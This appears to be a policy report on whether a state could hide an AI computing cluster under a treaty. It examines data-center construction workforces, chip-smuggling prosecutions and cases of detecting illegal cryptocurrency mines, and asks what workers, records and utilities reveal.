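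Even a perfect estimate of a data center's size may not reveal who will use it, because AI companies rent much of their computing power under secret contracts. The user can also change during construction, so a builder who learned the customer's name at the start may later be wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, one Texas site began as an extension of the campus for OpenAI and Oracle, attracted reported interest from NVIDIA and Meta, and finally went to Microsoft.

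### Ajman and Memphis

Company announcements are not always reliable either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares public statements about two sites with images of them. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two projects are not fully independent.

One of the sites is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the previous day shows a perimeter and disturbed earth. An image from May 2024 already shows two fenced construction yards, but nothing in it indicates what they were for.

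Khazna's next claims appear less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it reported that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel visible in later images was only nearing completion in August. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The opening date also slipped, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for what Khazna called the initial phase. Any ironworker on the site would have known in April how much of the frame was standing. But Khazna had a commercial reason to exaggerate its progress, whereas a state hiding a cluster would want to understate it, so this case is weak evidence of how well images would expose a state's lies.

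The other site is Colossus, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that the AI company xAI built for 200,000 GPUs. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, revealed much of the information itself. In July 2024, it published a satellite image marking two substations, one of 8 MW and a future one of 150 MW. A later image shows a third substation about the same size as the second, from which the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility's statements support that figure, but it had announced the extra 150 MW in May 2025, months before the image, so this was not a blind test. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged more widely, from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

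Local people were more interested in the gas turbines xAI had installed to power the site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12. The photographs revealed a permit breach at a site whose address and owner were already public.

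The Federation's analyst considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, especially small ones inside existing buildings. The images are far more useful once somebody supplies an address, which most workers on a site could do. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold. A state could hide the layout from satellites by refitting an old building, but the workers who laid out the floor would still know the number of rows.

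### How many people build a site

Stargate Abilene has the best public record of a growing workforce. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) reported about 2,000 people on the site each day and expected nearly 5,000. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the number at around 3,000 in July. Late that year, Crusoe thanked 7,000 workers who came "every day", in a post quoted in W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. A figure in a thank-you post is less reliable than payroll records, but if it is right, the workforce exceeded Crusoe's forecast by about 40%.

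Daily counts of workers leave out everyone who has already left the project. *Made in Wisconsin*, from Microsoft, gives a daily peak of just over 3,000 workers at Fairwater. Microsoft (2026) puts the total over two years at nearly 10,000, about 3.3 times the peak. A Microsoft (2025) leaflet forecast 12.1 million hours of work for the company's new data centers there. If that covers the same project, the average worker spent about 1,200 hours on the site, or seven months of full-time work. The finished facility has nearly 550 permanent staff.

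Meta's Hyperion site in rural Louisiana is larger and will take longer to build. Meta's *One Year In* (2025) reports 3,700 construction workers in the first year and a forecast peak of 5,000. Meta later expanded the plan to 5 GW of IT power, and the forecast peak rose to 7,500, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many workers a hidden cluster would need. Abilene's 7,000 workers and planned 1.2 GW of site power come to 5.8 workers per megawatt. Hyperion's forecast comes to 1.5 per megawatt of IT power. The table applies both ratios to the example cluster of 100,000 H100s (130 MW of IT power, 169 MW in all) and to the smaller 10 MW site (13 MW in all). The totals are the peak number of workers multiplied by 3.3, the ratio at Fairwater.

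| Basis | 130 MW cluster, peak | 130 MW cluster, total | 10 MW site, peak | 10 MW site, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 1,000 | 3,300 | 75 | 250 |
| Hyperion | 200 | 650 | 15 | 50 |

The Abilene row is probably the better guide to a cluster built quickly. Hyperion's builders will spread their work over years, which keeps the peak workforce low for the site's size and probably makes the total larger than the table implies. Neither ratio is reliable at 10 MW, because some jobs need the same crew for a small hall as for a large one. Refitting an existing building would require fewer earthmovers, concrete workers and ironworkers.

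Many of these people would never see a server. Microsoft's list of trades at Fairwater includes carpenters, structural steel workers and concrete workers, most of whom can finish before the racks arrive. Many of those who stay longer are electricians. Rosendin, an electrical contractor at Abilene, told Construction Digest that its craft workforce there had peaked at about 1,800. If the two peaks coincided, that was about a quarter of the 7,000. At the same share, a 1,000-person crew would include around 250 people with some idea of the site's electrical load.

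People who don't work on a project can also learn about it. Meta says that Hyperion's three general contractors have used more than 160 Louisiana businesses and that dozens of local food vendors provide meals on the site. Goldman (2026), in *Fortune*, describes a couple preparing more than 1,600 tacos for the builders. A caterer with an order that size could guess fairly well how many workers there were, but not what they were building.

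### Worker camps

Remote sites may have too few local workers and too few beds for workers from elsewhere. In Dickens County, Texas, Galaxy Digital is converting a former Bitcoin mine into a 1.6 GW data center. The lodging company Target Hospitality agreed to build a 250-bed camp for the project and later added 800 beds, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in the Butler Eagle. Target expects the camp to eventually hold 1,500 people. Gizmodo's *Coming Soon, From the People Behind ICE Detention Camps* describes a camp that resembles a forward military base and offers free steak dinners and simulated golf.

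The practice of building villages for workers comes from the oil industry, whose lodging companies have moved into data centers. Bisnow, a property news site, reports that two other companies are building a 31-acre workers' village with a national contractor.

An on-site workers' camp could help a state that wanted secrecy, since workers who eat and sleep there have less contact with the nearest town. But the camp also needs its own staff. Target Hospitality's *Mission-critical turnkey services for remote data center builds* lists cooks, cleaners, drivers, guards, medical services and waste management. The staff would know where the camp was and roughly how many workers lived there, and some could talk about it when they went home at the end of a contract.

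Builders also move between projects. Bisnow reported a complaint that one project had taken 400 people who could have been working in Virginia or Abilene. An electrician who had worked at an open AI site would recognise the same equipment at a secret one, even if told it was for something else. Contractors might also notice if several hundred specialists disappeared from a tight labour market, but they could easily assume the workers had gone to an ordinary project elsewhere.

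### Non-disclosure agreements and code names

Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before they discuss a project. Sociologist Eric Bonds and his student Viktor Newby sent public records requests to every locality in Virginia with a proposed or existing data center. They found at least one such agreement in 25 of 31 localities, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. The AI Now Institute repeats the figure, and Noël, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, gives a matching 80%, so all three sources probably rely on the same survey. It covers only Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world.

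Non-disclosure agreements often cover the facts a verifier would want most. Uphaus (2024) reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that agreements around Fredericksburg, Virginia, commonly prevented officials from disclosing a project's size and its demand for energy and water, and sometimes the company's name. A developer can also buy land through a shell company so the parent company's name does not appear in the sale.

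Code names are also common, but they hide little once a project needs paperwork. The Abilene campus was called "Project Ludicrous" in July 2024, according to DC Byte's *Abilene Clean Campus (Stargate Site 1)*. One building there appears as "Project Plaid" in the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), a filing under the state's rules on access for disabled people. The filing also lists Crusoe's name, the street address, a floor area of 484,960 square feet and a cost of $384 million.

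Residents have obtained other details through public records requests. The Virginia Coalition for Open Government (2026) reports that a campaigner in Culpeper, Virginia, obtained emails that he said revealed private coordination between town planners and developers. In Orange County, officials first withheld two nondisclosure agreements under an exemption for confidential business records, and the elected board then took up the matter, according to SWVA Today.

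In Wisconsin, an environmental group requested figures on water use at Microsoft's site, and another group later sued the city of Racine to obtain them. City data put the use at 8.4 million gallons a year, with a peak of 234,000 gallons in a day, according to The Daily Reporter (2025). The number would have been a poor guide to the site's size, because evaporating that much water in a year removes only about 2.5 MW of heat on average, a tiny fraction of what a large AI data center gives off. Air-cooled equipment can remove the rest without evaporating water.

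No builder, driver or electrician in these cases exposed a site that its owner wanted to hide. Contractors did release some information as publicity, and Epoch AI learned about Hyperion partly from a construction company's account of its own work there. The absence of worker whistleblowers is weak evidence about what would happen under a treaty, because workers had little to reveal when building the sites was legal and the owners usually planned to announce them anyway.

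### What open records contribute

Epoch AI argues that gigawatt-scale sites are hard to keep secret because their cooling systems are conspicuous and thousands of workers from many firms are difficult to vet. It considers such a project much harder to hide than the Manhattan Project. The argument is convincing for a site the size of Abilene, but much less so for a 10 MW hall with perhaps 75 builders and equipment that would look normal at a factory.

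The evidence also comes only from sites that somebody found. Epoch AI can check its power estimates for known sites against permits and company figures, but it has no comparable way to measure how often it misses a data center. Even in the United States, with public permits and a free press, basic totals are uncertain. Slow Boring, an American policy newsletter, tried to find out whether the number of new data center projects was rising and could not.

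A state hiding a cluster could stop most of these public disclosures by law. It could classify the permits, forbid the utility from publishing maps and keep reporters away from the site. But satellites could still photograph the site, and the state would still need workers, who could reveal what they knew.

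## What chip smuggling cases show about logistics workers

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to export advanced accelerators to China, and many traders have shipped them there without one. These traders need packers, drivers and customs brokers, as a state supplying a hidden cluster would. Court cases and press investigations therefore give some idea of what such workers see and whether they report it. Most of the charges are still unproven, and several defendants deny them.

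### Operation Gatekeeper

In December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced that they had broken up a smuggling ring. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, the ring had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China, a news magazine that reconstructed the scheme from court documents.

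Hsu bought his first 60 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million and told its compliance team that the final user was American. An international courier collected them in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong. Sixty baseboards hold up to 480 chips but weigh only about 1.4 tonnes before packaging, so the courier had little reason to think the load was unusual.

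In February 2025, agents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, stopped a shipment in Atlanta that was part of the second order. Hsu then switched to a network of warehouses around New York City, where workers opened the boxes and covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with stickers that read "SANDKYAN", a fake brand. Prosecutors say that Gong used a Chinese-language group chat of 20 to 30 members to tell the workers where to go and what to cover. The export papers described the chips as "adapters". The workers did not need to know who the buyer was, but they knew more than the courier because they had seen both the real label and the false one.

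In early May 2025, agents "received information" about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse that were bound for China. Two days later, an undercover agent went to the warehouse and talked to the workers, and other agents soon removed the chips. The informant's identity is not public. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that a person had reported the chips "out of the goodness of their heart", while arguing for a bill that would reward such informants. That person could have been a packer, a neighbour or a rival trader.

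The smugglers thought thieves had taken the chips, so they offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. Before they paid, Yuan organised a team to inspect the goods. He ran a Virginia firm that installs and manages data centers, and at least four of its employees took part. They opened the "SANDKYAN" boxes and compared the contents with photographs that showed Nvidia labels. According to the US Department of Justice, Yuan agreed to direct the inspectors not to say the goods were going to China. If he passed that instruction on, the inspectors would have learned where the goods were going. Three lorries then came for the chips, and the agents seized the load. The Wire China does not report what the drivers knew.

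The buyer of the second order in this case was a Hong Kong logistics firm, which The Wire China links to a Shenzhen company that specialises in moving data center equipment. A worker who had reported suspicions to a manager at either firm might have been telling one of the smugglers.

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged one of the company's co-founders, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, all of whom have pleaded not guilty. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 while claiming to be their final user. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand*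 (2026) cites unnamed sources who identify the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm, and say that some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba denies any involvement, and American authorities have not publicly accused either OBON or Alibaba.

Many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer. A shipping and logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Servers worth at least $510 million took this route between late April and mid-May 2025. The repackers must have seen that they were handling servers and that someone wanted the boxes unmarked. Prosecutors do not say what anyone told the repackers, and do not credit them with exposing the scheme.

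Supermicro's own staff were the first to have doubts. Sales to the buyer grew so fast that the company's compliance team, which checks that customers obey export law, ordered an audit and paused shipments in October 2024. It paused them again briefly in April 2025. Before another audit that August, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working copies of servers that had already left for China.

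The broker and an associate later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. An honest warehouse worker could have counted the boxes correctly, read a serial number from each and still been wrong about where the real servers were. Switching on a random sample would have been a better test, because a dummy draws no power and performs no computation.

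According to the indictment, quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the buyer also "did not have the capacity to store or use" such quantities of servers. At Epoch AI's usual rate of $26 billion per gigawatt, $2.5 billion of servers would need about 96 MW of IT power, but OBON had announced one small data center in Bangkok. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), based mainly on the indictment, says that one defendant helped produce false leases for data center space and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An independent auditor could have asked the supposed landlords, or their utilities, how much power they had set aside for this customer.

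Several days after the August audit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to the buyer. Neither Bloomberg nor the Justice Department explains why.

### A data center in Taiwan that was too small

Inspectors in Taiwan visited a site that plainly could not run the servers on order, but no one spoke up and the sale went ahead. The order was for 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, which would have drawn about 2 MW in total if each server held eight chips. A trading firm, Flying Tiger Tech, declared that it would use all of them in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, any order of eight or more servers required an on-site inspection, so the firm presented a quotation for space in a commercial data center as if it were a lease. In September 2025, the inspectors found a working site without the racks, power or bandwidth for 130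 servers.

In one Taiwanese case, the people best placed to notice that AI servers were being smuggled to China allegedly took part in the scheme. Prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, including one Nvidia employee and two Supermicro employees, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). The Nvidia employee had allegedly emailed headquarters to say that the inspection was complete. *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人*, from Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, reports that one Supermicro manager learned where the servers were really going and took a share of the profits, and that data center staff helped plan the evasion. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight defendants, including a head of customs clearance and a data center project manager.

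Seventy-four of the servers reached China, most of them through Indonesia. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the other 56 on their way to Japan. The exporters then needed a permit for high-technology goods and applied for one using faked pages from Supermicro's website.

The same prosecutors' office had detained three men in May over shipments of Supermicro servers to Hong Kong. Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong* reports that the men allegedly wrote a false product name and destination on the export declaration. A customs broker often knows only what the exporter writes on that form. The alleged plan failed when coast guard officers searched 12 locations and found 50 servers.

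### The Shanghai site

We learn little from the American cases about what happens once the chips reach China. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed hardware from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, at a Shanghai data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a reprint of the story, explains how reporters found the hardware. One firm had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the rack.

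The other firm had described a GB200 server, also from the Blackwell generation, in documents for a separate loan, made by a leasing company owned by a local government agency. It had also disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such equipment was too big to smuggle. Workers must have unloaded the two-metre, 1.5-tonne rack, moved it into the hall and connected its coolant hoses, and a trained installer would have recognised the model. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention any of these workers. It is also unknown how the rack reached Shanghai.

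A trade record shows what a customs broker could have noticed. In May 2025, the second firm received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis". The unit price was $264,108, which implies about 42 units. That price is far too high for a storage chassis but normal for a server with H100 or H200 chips, and the product code was the one for computing servers. A broker who compared the description with the price could have realised that one of them was wrong, as the calculation from declared value would predict.

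The site has ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under American investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Bloomberg has no evidence that the company itself sent Nvidia hardware there. Local media have said the site could house as many as 800,000 servers. The loan papers cover only a tiny fraction of that number, and they don't cover equipment the firms did not pledge.

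Bloomberg had similarly used public records in July 2025, when it examined tenders, investment approvals and company filings for data centers in western China. The records described plans to use about 115,000 H100 and H200 chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with the American investigations doubted that any smuggling network could supply that many. A tender can show that a company wants restricted chips but not whether they arrived, which an installer would know.

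### How many chips got through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e of computing power into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power, and would be enough for more than six clusters of 100,000 H100e.

Epoch AI calculates the number in two ways. One starts with chips that court documents or journalists say have left legal supply chains:

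smuggled computing power = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share that anyone detected

The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100e, including 141,000 from Supermicro's buyer and 111,000 from Megaspeed. The Megaspeed figure is based on missing chips, since the company imported at least 136,000 but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI reduces these figures because some allegations may be false and some chips may have gone elsewhere. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. For Hsu's company, it counts only the 1,776 chips believed to have arrived, about a quarter of what he ordered.

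A simplified version of the calculation takes the midpoints of the ranges for the two big cases, which leaves about 190,000 H100e. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for the general accuracy of the reports gives 153,000, and dividing that by a detection rate of 24.5% gives about 620,000. Epoch AI runs the calculation thousands of times with different values for each assumption and gets a median of 530,000.

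The other method starts with the black market inside China and multiplies the number of sellers by the chips each sells in a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The method gives a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published estimate combines both methods, with more weight on the one based on diversions.

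The documented total is about 43% of the median estimate, but that share depends mostly on the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Documented cases account for almost all of the smuggling at the low end of Epoch AI's range and less than a fifth at the high end. The market method is a partial check, but its data come from sellers who talked to reporters, and the most secretive sellers probably did not.

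The documented total has also grown in large jumps. Without the allegations about Supermicro's buyer and Megaspeed, it would be about 30,000 H100e, close to the 25,000 chips that American officials thought had reached China in mid-2025. Those later allegations raised the total almost tenfold in under a year, and many of the chips had left long before. Epoch AI points out that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting the goods, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. Such late detection would help less against a hidden cluster, which might finish a forbidden training run before anyone traced its hardware.

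In an earlier report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's median for the same year is 169,000, but the agreement is little evidence that either figure is right, because Epoch AI took its market method and many of its figures from Grunewald and Fist. The newer study adds evidence about 2025, when more powerful chips began to arrive.

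### Who exposed the schemes

In a smaller American case, three men allegedly tried to buy chips from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Nvidia said the buyers had failed its checks and received nothing, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, so logistics workers had no chips to handle. Information Age's *Trio arrested over Nvidia AI chip smuggling plot* reports that border officers later found messages about the plan on one man's phone and laptop.

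The other case concerns Janford Realtor, a Florida company that prosecutors say never sold any property and shipped chips through Malaysia and Thailand. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* describes it as a front. A driver collecting processors from a real estate company might have found that strange, but nobody has credited a driver with reporting it.

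The table sorts the known exposures by where the information came from. Some schemes appear more than once, because different people uncovered different parts.

| Source | What it exposed | Known role of logistics workers |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip, then an undercover agent | Chips in the New Jersey warehouse | The tipster may have been one, and workers talked to the agent |
| Export control agents, customs and border officers | Hsu's Atlanta shipment, the last 56 Taiwanese servers, messages about the Thai orders | None |
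| Staff of the chip or server maker | Doubts about Supermicro's buyer, the failed Thai orders | None |
| Traders who talked to reporters | Sellers and prices on the Chinese black market | Some traders had moved the chips themselves |
| Journalists using tenders, loan papers and trade data | The Shanghai hardware, the plans for western China | None |
| Tracking device in a shipment | None of these cases, as far as the published accounts show | None |

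No packer, driver, freight forwarder or customs broker is publicly known to have reported any of these schemes, with the possible exception of the New Jersey informant. There could be others, since prosecutors have good reason to protect their sources and it is unclear how the Janford investigation began. But the cases involved at least dozens of handlers, some of whom had replaced labels or removed servers from marked boxes, so even clear signs of concealment did not reliably lead to a report.

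The undercover agent's visit suggests that questioning these workers is a more promising approach, since they may answer even if they would never contact the authorities. But the agent needed the tip and the freedom to enter the building. Foreign inspectors would need a treaty right to enter and ask questions.

Traders inside China were much more open with strangers. According to Epoch AI, *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25, while a *New York Times* reporter spoke to 11. The traders wanted buyers and had little to fear from Chinese law. China lets people receive and resell the chips if the importer pays the duties, according to Τα Νέα's *FT* (2025), a Greek summary of a *Financial Times* investigation. One data center operator quoted there said export controls would not keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and only produced huge profits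 for middlemen.

### Smugglers compared with a state

The smugglers had no power over the American and Taiwanese officials who caught them. American agents could detain freight in Atlanta and enter a warehouse in New Jersey, and Taiwanese customs could demand a permit. A state hiding a cluster on its own territory would control the officials there. It could tell customs to let a shipment through, issue genuine papers that misdescribe the cargo, or send soldiers to collect the crates. If its own factories made the chips, no foreign customs officer would handle them.

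Companies also left evidence of the trade because China tolerated it. One borrower disclosed a serial number to get a loan, since it had no reason to hide the rack from a Chinese lender. Another company posted tenders to find suppliers. Under a treaty, a state could classify those records and punish any trader who spoke to a reporter. The ease with which journalists found restricted chips in China is therefore a poor guide to how easily they would find a cluster that the state was hiding.

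The comparison of chip purchases with power capacity would be harder to defeat. A state could divert chips it had officially bought for a declared data center, but that site would then have more accelerators on paper than it had the power to run. Supermicro's buyer and Flying Tiger Tech both had this problem, and both allegedly used false documents to hide it. A logistics worker could report how many servers were delivered, and an electrician could report the site's real power capacity. The difference would show how many accelerators were missing, but not where they had gone.

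## How utilities find illegal cryptocurrency mines

Several governments already search for one kind of hidden computing, bitcoin mining, through the electricity it uses. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make trillions of calculations a second to earn new coins. China banned mining in June 2021, and Iran allows it only with a licence. In Malaysia, mining is a crime if the miner tampers with a meter, taps a power line or lacks the required licences, according to Lowyat.NET's *Deputy Home Minister*. These searches are the closest available test of whether utility workers and neighbours notice concealed electricity use.

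### How a utility notices a mine

Electricity reaches a district through a feeder, a line that runs from a substation to many customers. A utility can measure what enters the feeder and compare it with what the customers' meters record:

unexplained use = electricity entering the feeder − total of customers' meters − expected losses in wires and transformers

Suppose a feeder carries 5 MW on average, customers' meters add up to 4.5 MW, and the equipment should lose 0.2 MW. That leaves 0.3 MW unaccounted for, enough to run about 86 mining machines at 3.5 kW each. A mine of ten machines would account for only 0.7% of the feeder's load, so a small error in the expected losses could hide it.

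This calculation only narrows the search to a neighbourhood. *A Novel Combined Data-Driven Approach for Electricity Theft Detection* (2024) narrows it further by pairing "observer meters", which record the supply to a whole area, with customers' smart meters, and comparing each customer's load profile with the unexplained loss. This should work less well against a mine that bypasses its meter completely, because the mine draws the same power all day and the loss doesn't rise and fall with any customer's recorded use. The utility may then have to send inspectors along the line.

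If the mine's power does go through the meter, the pattern of use is a better clue. Smart meters commonly send a reading every 15 to 30 minutes. The method in *EnThM* (2026) compares a customer's new readings with the running average of earlier ones, allowing for daily and seasonal changes. It achieved high accuracy on benchmark data. It would work less well for a customer who had mined since the meter was installed, because there would be no normal period to compare the new readings with.

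Mines also use far more power than homes. One machine uses about 2,650 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month, ten times as much as an average Iranian home, according to Hadi Sefidmou, who oversees mining for Iran's state power company Tavanir, in ILNA's *برنامه برای شناسایی بیش از ۵۰۰ هزار ماینر غیرمجاز*. The machines run all night, when most homes use little. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan's *بازگشت برق ۲۲۰ هزار خانوار به شبکه با کشف ۲۲ هزار ماینر* reports that demand between 1 and 6 a.m. grew by more than 10%. It attributes much of the growth to hidden miners, though air conditioning on hot nights could explain some of the increase.

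Where customers have no meters, a utility can measure only the district's total electricity use. Residents of Svaneti, a mountain region of Georgia, receive free electricity. According to Qazinform's *Georgia launches crackdown on illegal crypto mining*, the Svaneti municipality of Mestia used about 133 million kWh in 2025, much more than many other municipalities. That is an average of 15 MW. Police raided six places there and seized around 150 machines, which would draw only about 0.5 MW. The government now plans to install meters.

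Neighbours may notice a mine's heat and the noise of its fans. In Malaysia, Sarawak Energy (2025) found 12 machines in an unoccupied house, where the miners had tried to avoid detection by connecting exhaust fans to the machines. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) describes 108 machines in an abandoned factory in a village. The machines had caused voltage drops, and residents had complained to the power company. Iranian investigators also look for security cameras on apparently empty buildings.

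### Informants in Iran

Iran has published the clearest figures on who finds the mines. Financial Tribune's *Whistleblowers Help Utility Co. Find Illegal Cryptominers*, probably from 2022, attributes 43% of detections to whistleblowers and 32% to Tavanir's inspectors. Other methods, such as analysing consumption records, account for the remaining quarter. A "whistleblower" here is anyone who reports a mine, and the article doesn't give separate figures for neighbours, landlords or electricians. Some of the inspectors' detections may also have relied on meter data, since inspectors can use consumption records to decide where to look.

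Local utilities combine the same methods. Mehr News Agency's *کشف و جمع آوری ۱۷۴۰ دستگاه ماینر غیر مجاز طی سال ۱۴۰۴* reports that the power company in Shiraz found 1,740 illegal mining machines in the Iranian year that ended in March 2026. The company compared customers' electricity use with their use in similar earlier periods, recorded the load on suspect feeders, and followed up tips from the public, the police and the courts.

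Tavanir pays people who report illegal mines. In 2021, it doubled the maximum reward to 200 million rials ($873), or 7.5 times the minimum monthly wage, as Sykes (2021) reported for Bloomberg. By August 2024, it was offering about $20 per machine, according to Iran International's *Iran offers bounties to stop crypto mining amid severe power shortage*. ILNA's *افزایش دو برابری پاداش معرفی ماینرهای غیرمجاز* gives a later scale in toman, each worth ten rials. An informant receives 3 million toman for each of the first ten machines, 2 million for each of the next ten and 1.5 million for each one after that, up to a maximum of 320 million toman for 200 machines. The previous rate was 1.5 million for every machine. Officials raised the payment for the first machines because the average site has fewer than ten.

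Informants report by text message, and Tavanir promises to keep their details confidential. Sefidmou calls public reports one of the most effective ways to find mines, but he helps run the programme and so has reason to praise it. Iran also has no comparison group without rewards, so it is unclear how many people would have reported anyway.

The number of machines seized is also uncertain. Financial Tribune reports 235,165 seized from 7,308 sites since 2020. Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*, from March 2025, reports just over 240,000 seized in the previous three years. If both figures were running totals, Tavanir would have seized only about 5,000 machines between the two reports, but Kayhan reports 19,500 seized in one year and over 22,000 in part of the next.

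Even the higher annual figures are much smaller than the estimates of machines still running. The head of Tehran province's power distributor put the number at about 427,000, according to WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*, and Sefidmou puts it at over 500,000. The highest estimate is based on a 2,400 MW fall in national demand during an internet outage in the 2025 conflict with Israel. Tavanir attributed the fall to more than 900,000 illegal machines shutting down, although the conflict probably closed shops and factories too.

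On these estimates, Tavanir finds between 2 and 5% of the machines in a year. If whistleblowers account for 43% of those discoveries, a machine has only about a 1 to 2% chance each year of being found through a tip. Tavanir may exaggerate the number of miners, since it blames them for blackouts. But even if the true number were a quarter of the lowest estimate, it would find only about a fifth of the machines each year. Informants can therefore supply nearly half of all discoveries even though most mines go undetected.

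### Stolen power in Malaysia

Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), has found many more sites than Iran has reported. According to a government reply to parliament, 13,827 premises used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025, costing TNB RM4.57 billion, or about $1.1 billion (Malay Mail, 2025). By May 2026, a deputy minister was putting the loss at RM700 million a year (Malay Mail, *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister*, 2026).

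The utility now monitors smart meters for signs of theft, according to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025). It also keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants, according to Eng's *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told*. A tip led to another mine in the city of Miri, New Sarawak Tribune reports in *Public tip-off leads to major power theft bust in Miri*. The deputy minister has asked the public to report suspicious use and warned landlords that they may be liable for what their tenants do, which gives landlords a reason to check. The national totals don't show how many mines were found through meters and how many through people.

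One recent case shows how quickly a search can work. Malay Mail's *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (2026) describes raids on three houses and a shop-house after about a month of mining. Police and TNB had gathered intelligence on the group, which had bypassed the meters. Police suspect two of the three arrested men of being outside technicians who did the wiring and installed the machines. In that role they would have known what the buildings contained, but they allegedly worked for the miners for about RM5,000 a month.

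The case also allows a rough estimate of how much power illegal miners steal across Malaysia. Seventy-one machines at 3.5 kW would use about 180,000 kWh in a month, and TNB valued the loss at RM67,502, or RM0.37 per kWh. At that price, losses of RM700 million a year correspond to an average load of around 215 MW. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 169 MW by itself.

### China after the ban

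China had more control over its grid and its miners than most governments, but it did not stop the mining. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) lists China's reported share of the world's mining power as zero in July and August 2021, 22.29% in September and 21.11% in January 2022. The January share is about 40 million trillion calculations a second. At 50 joules per trillion calculations, a plausible average for the time, the machines would have drawn about 2 GW, as much as a dozen of the example clusters.

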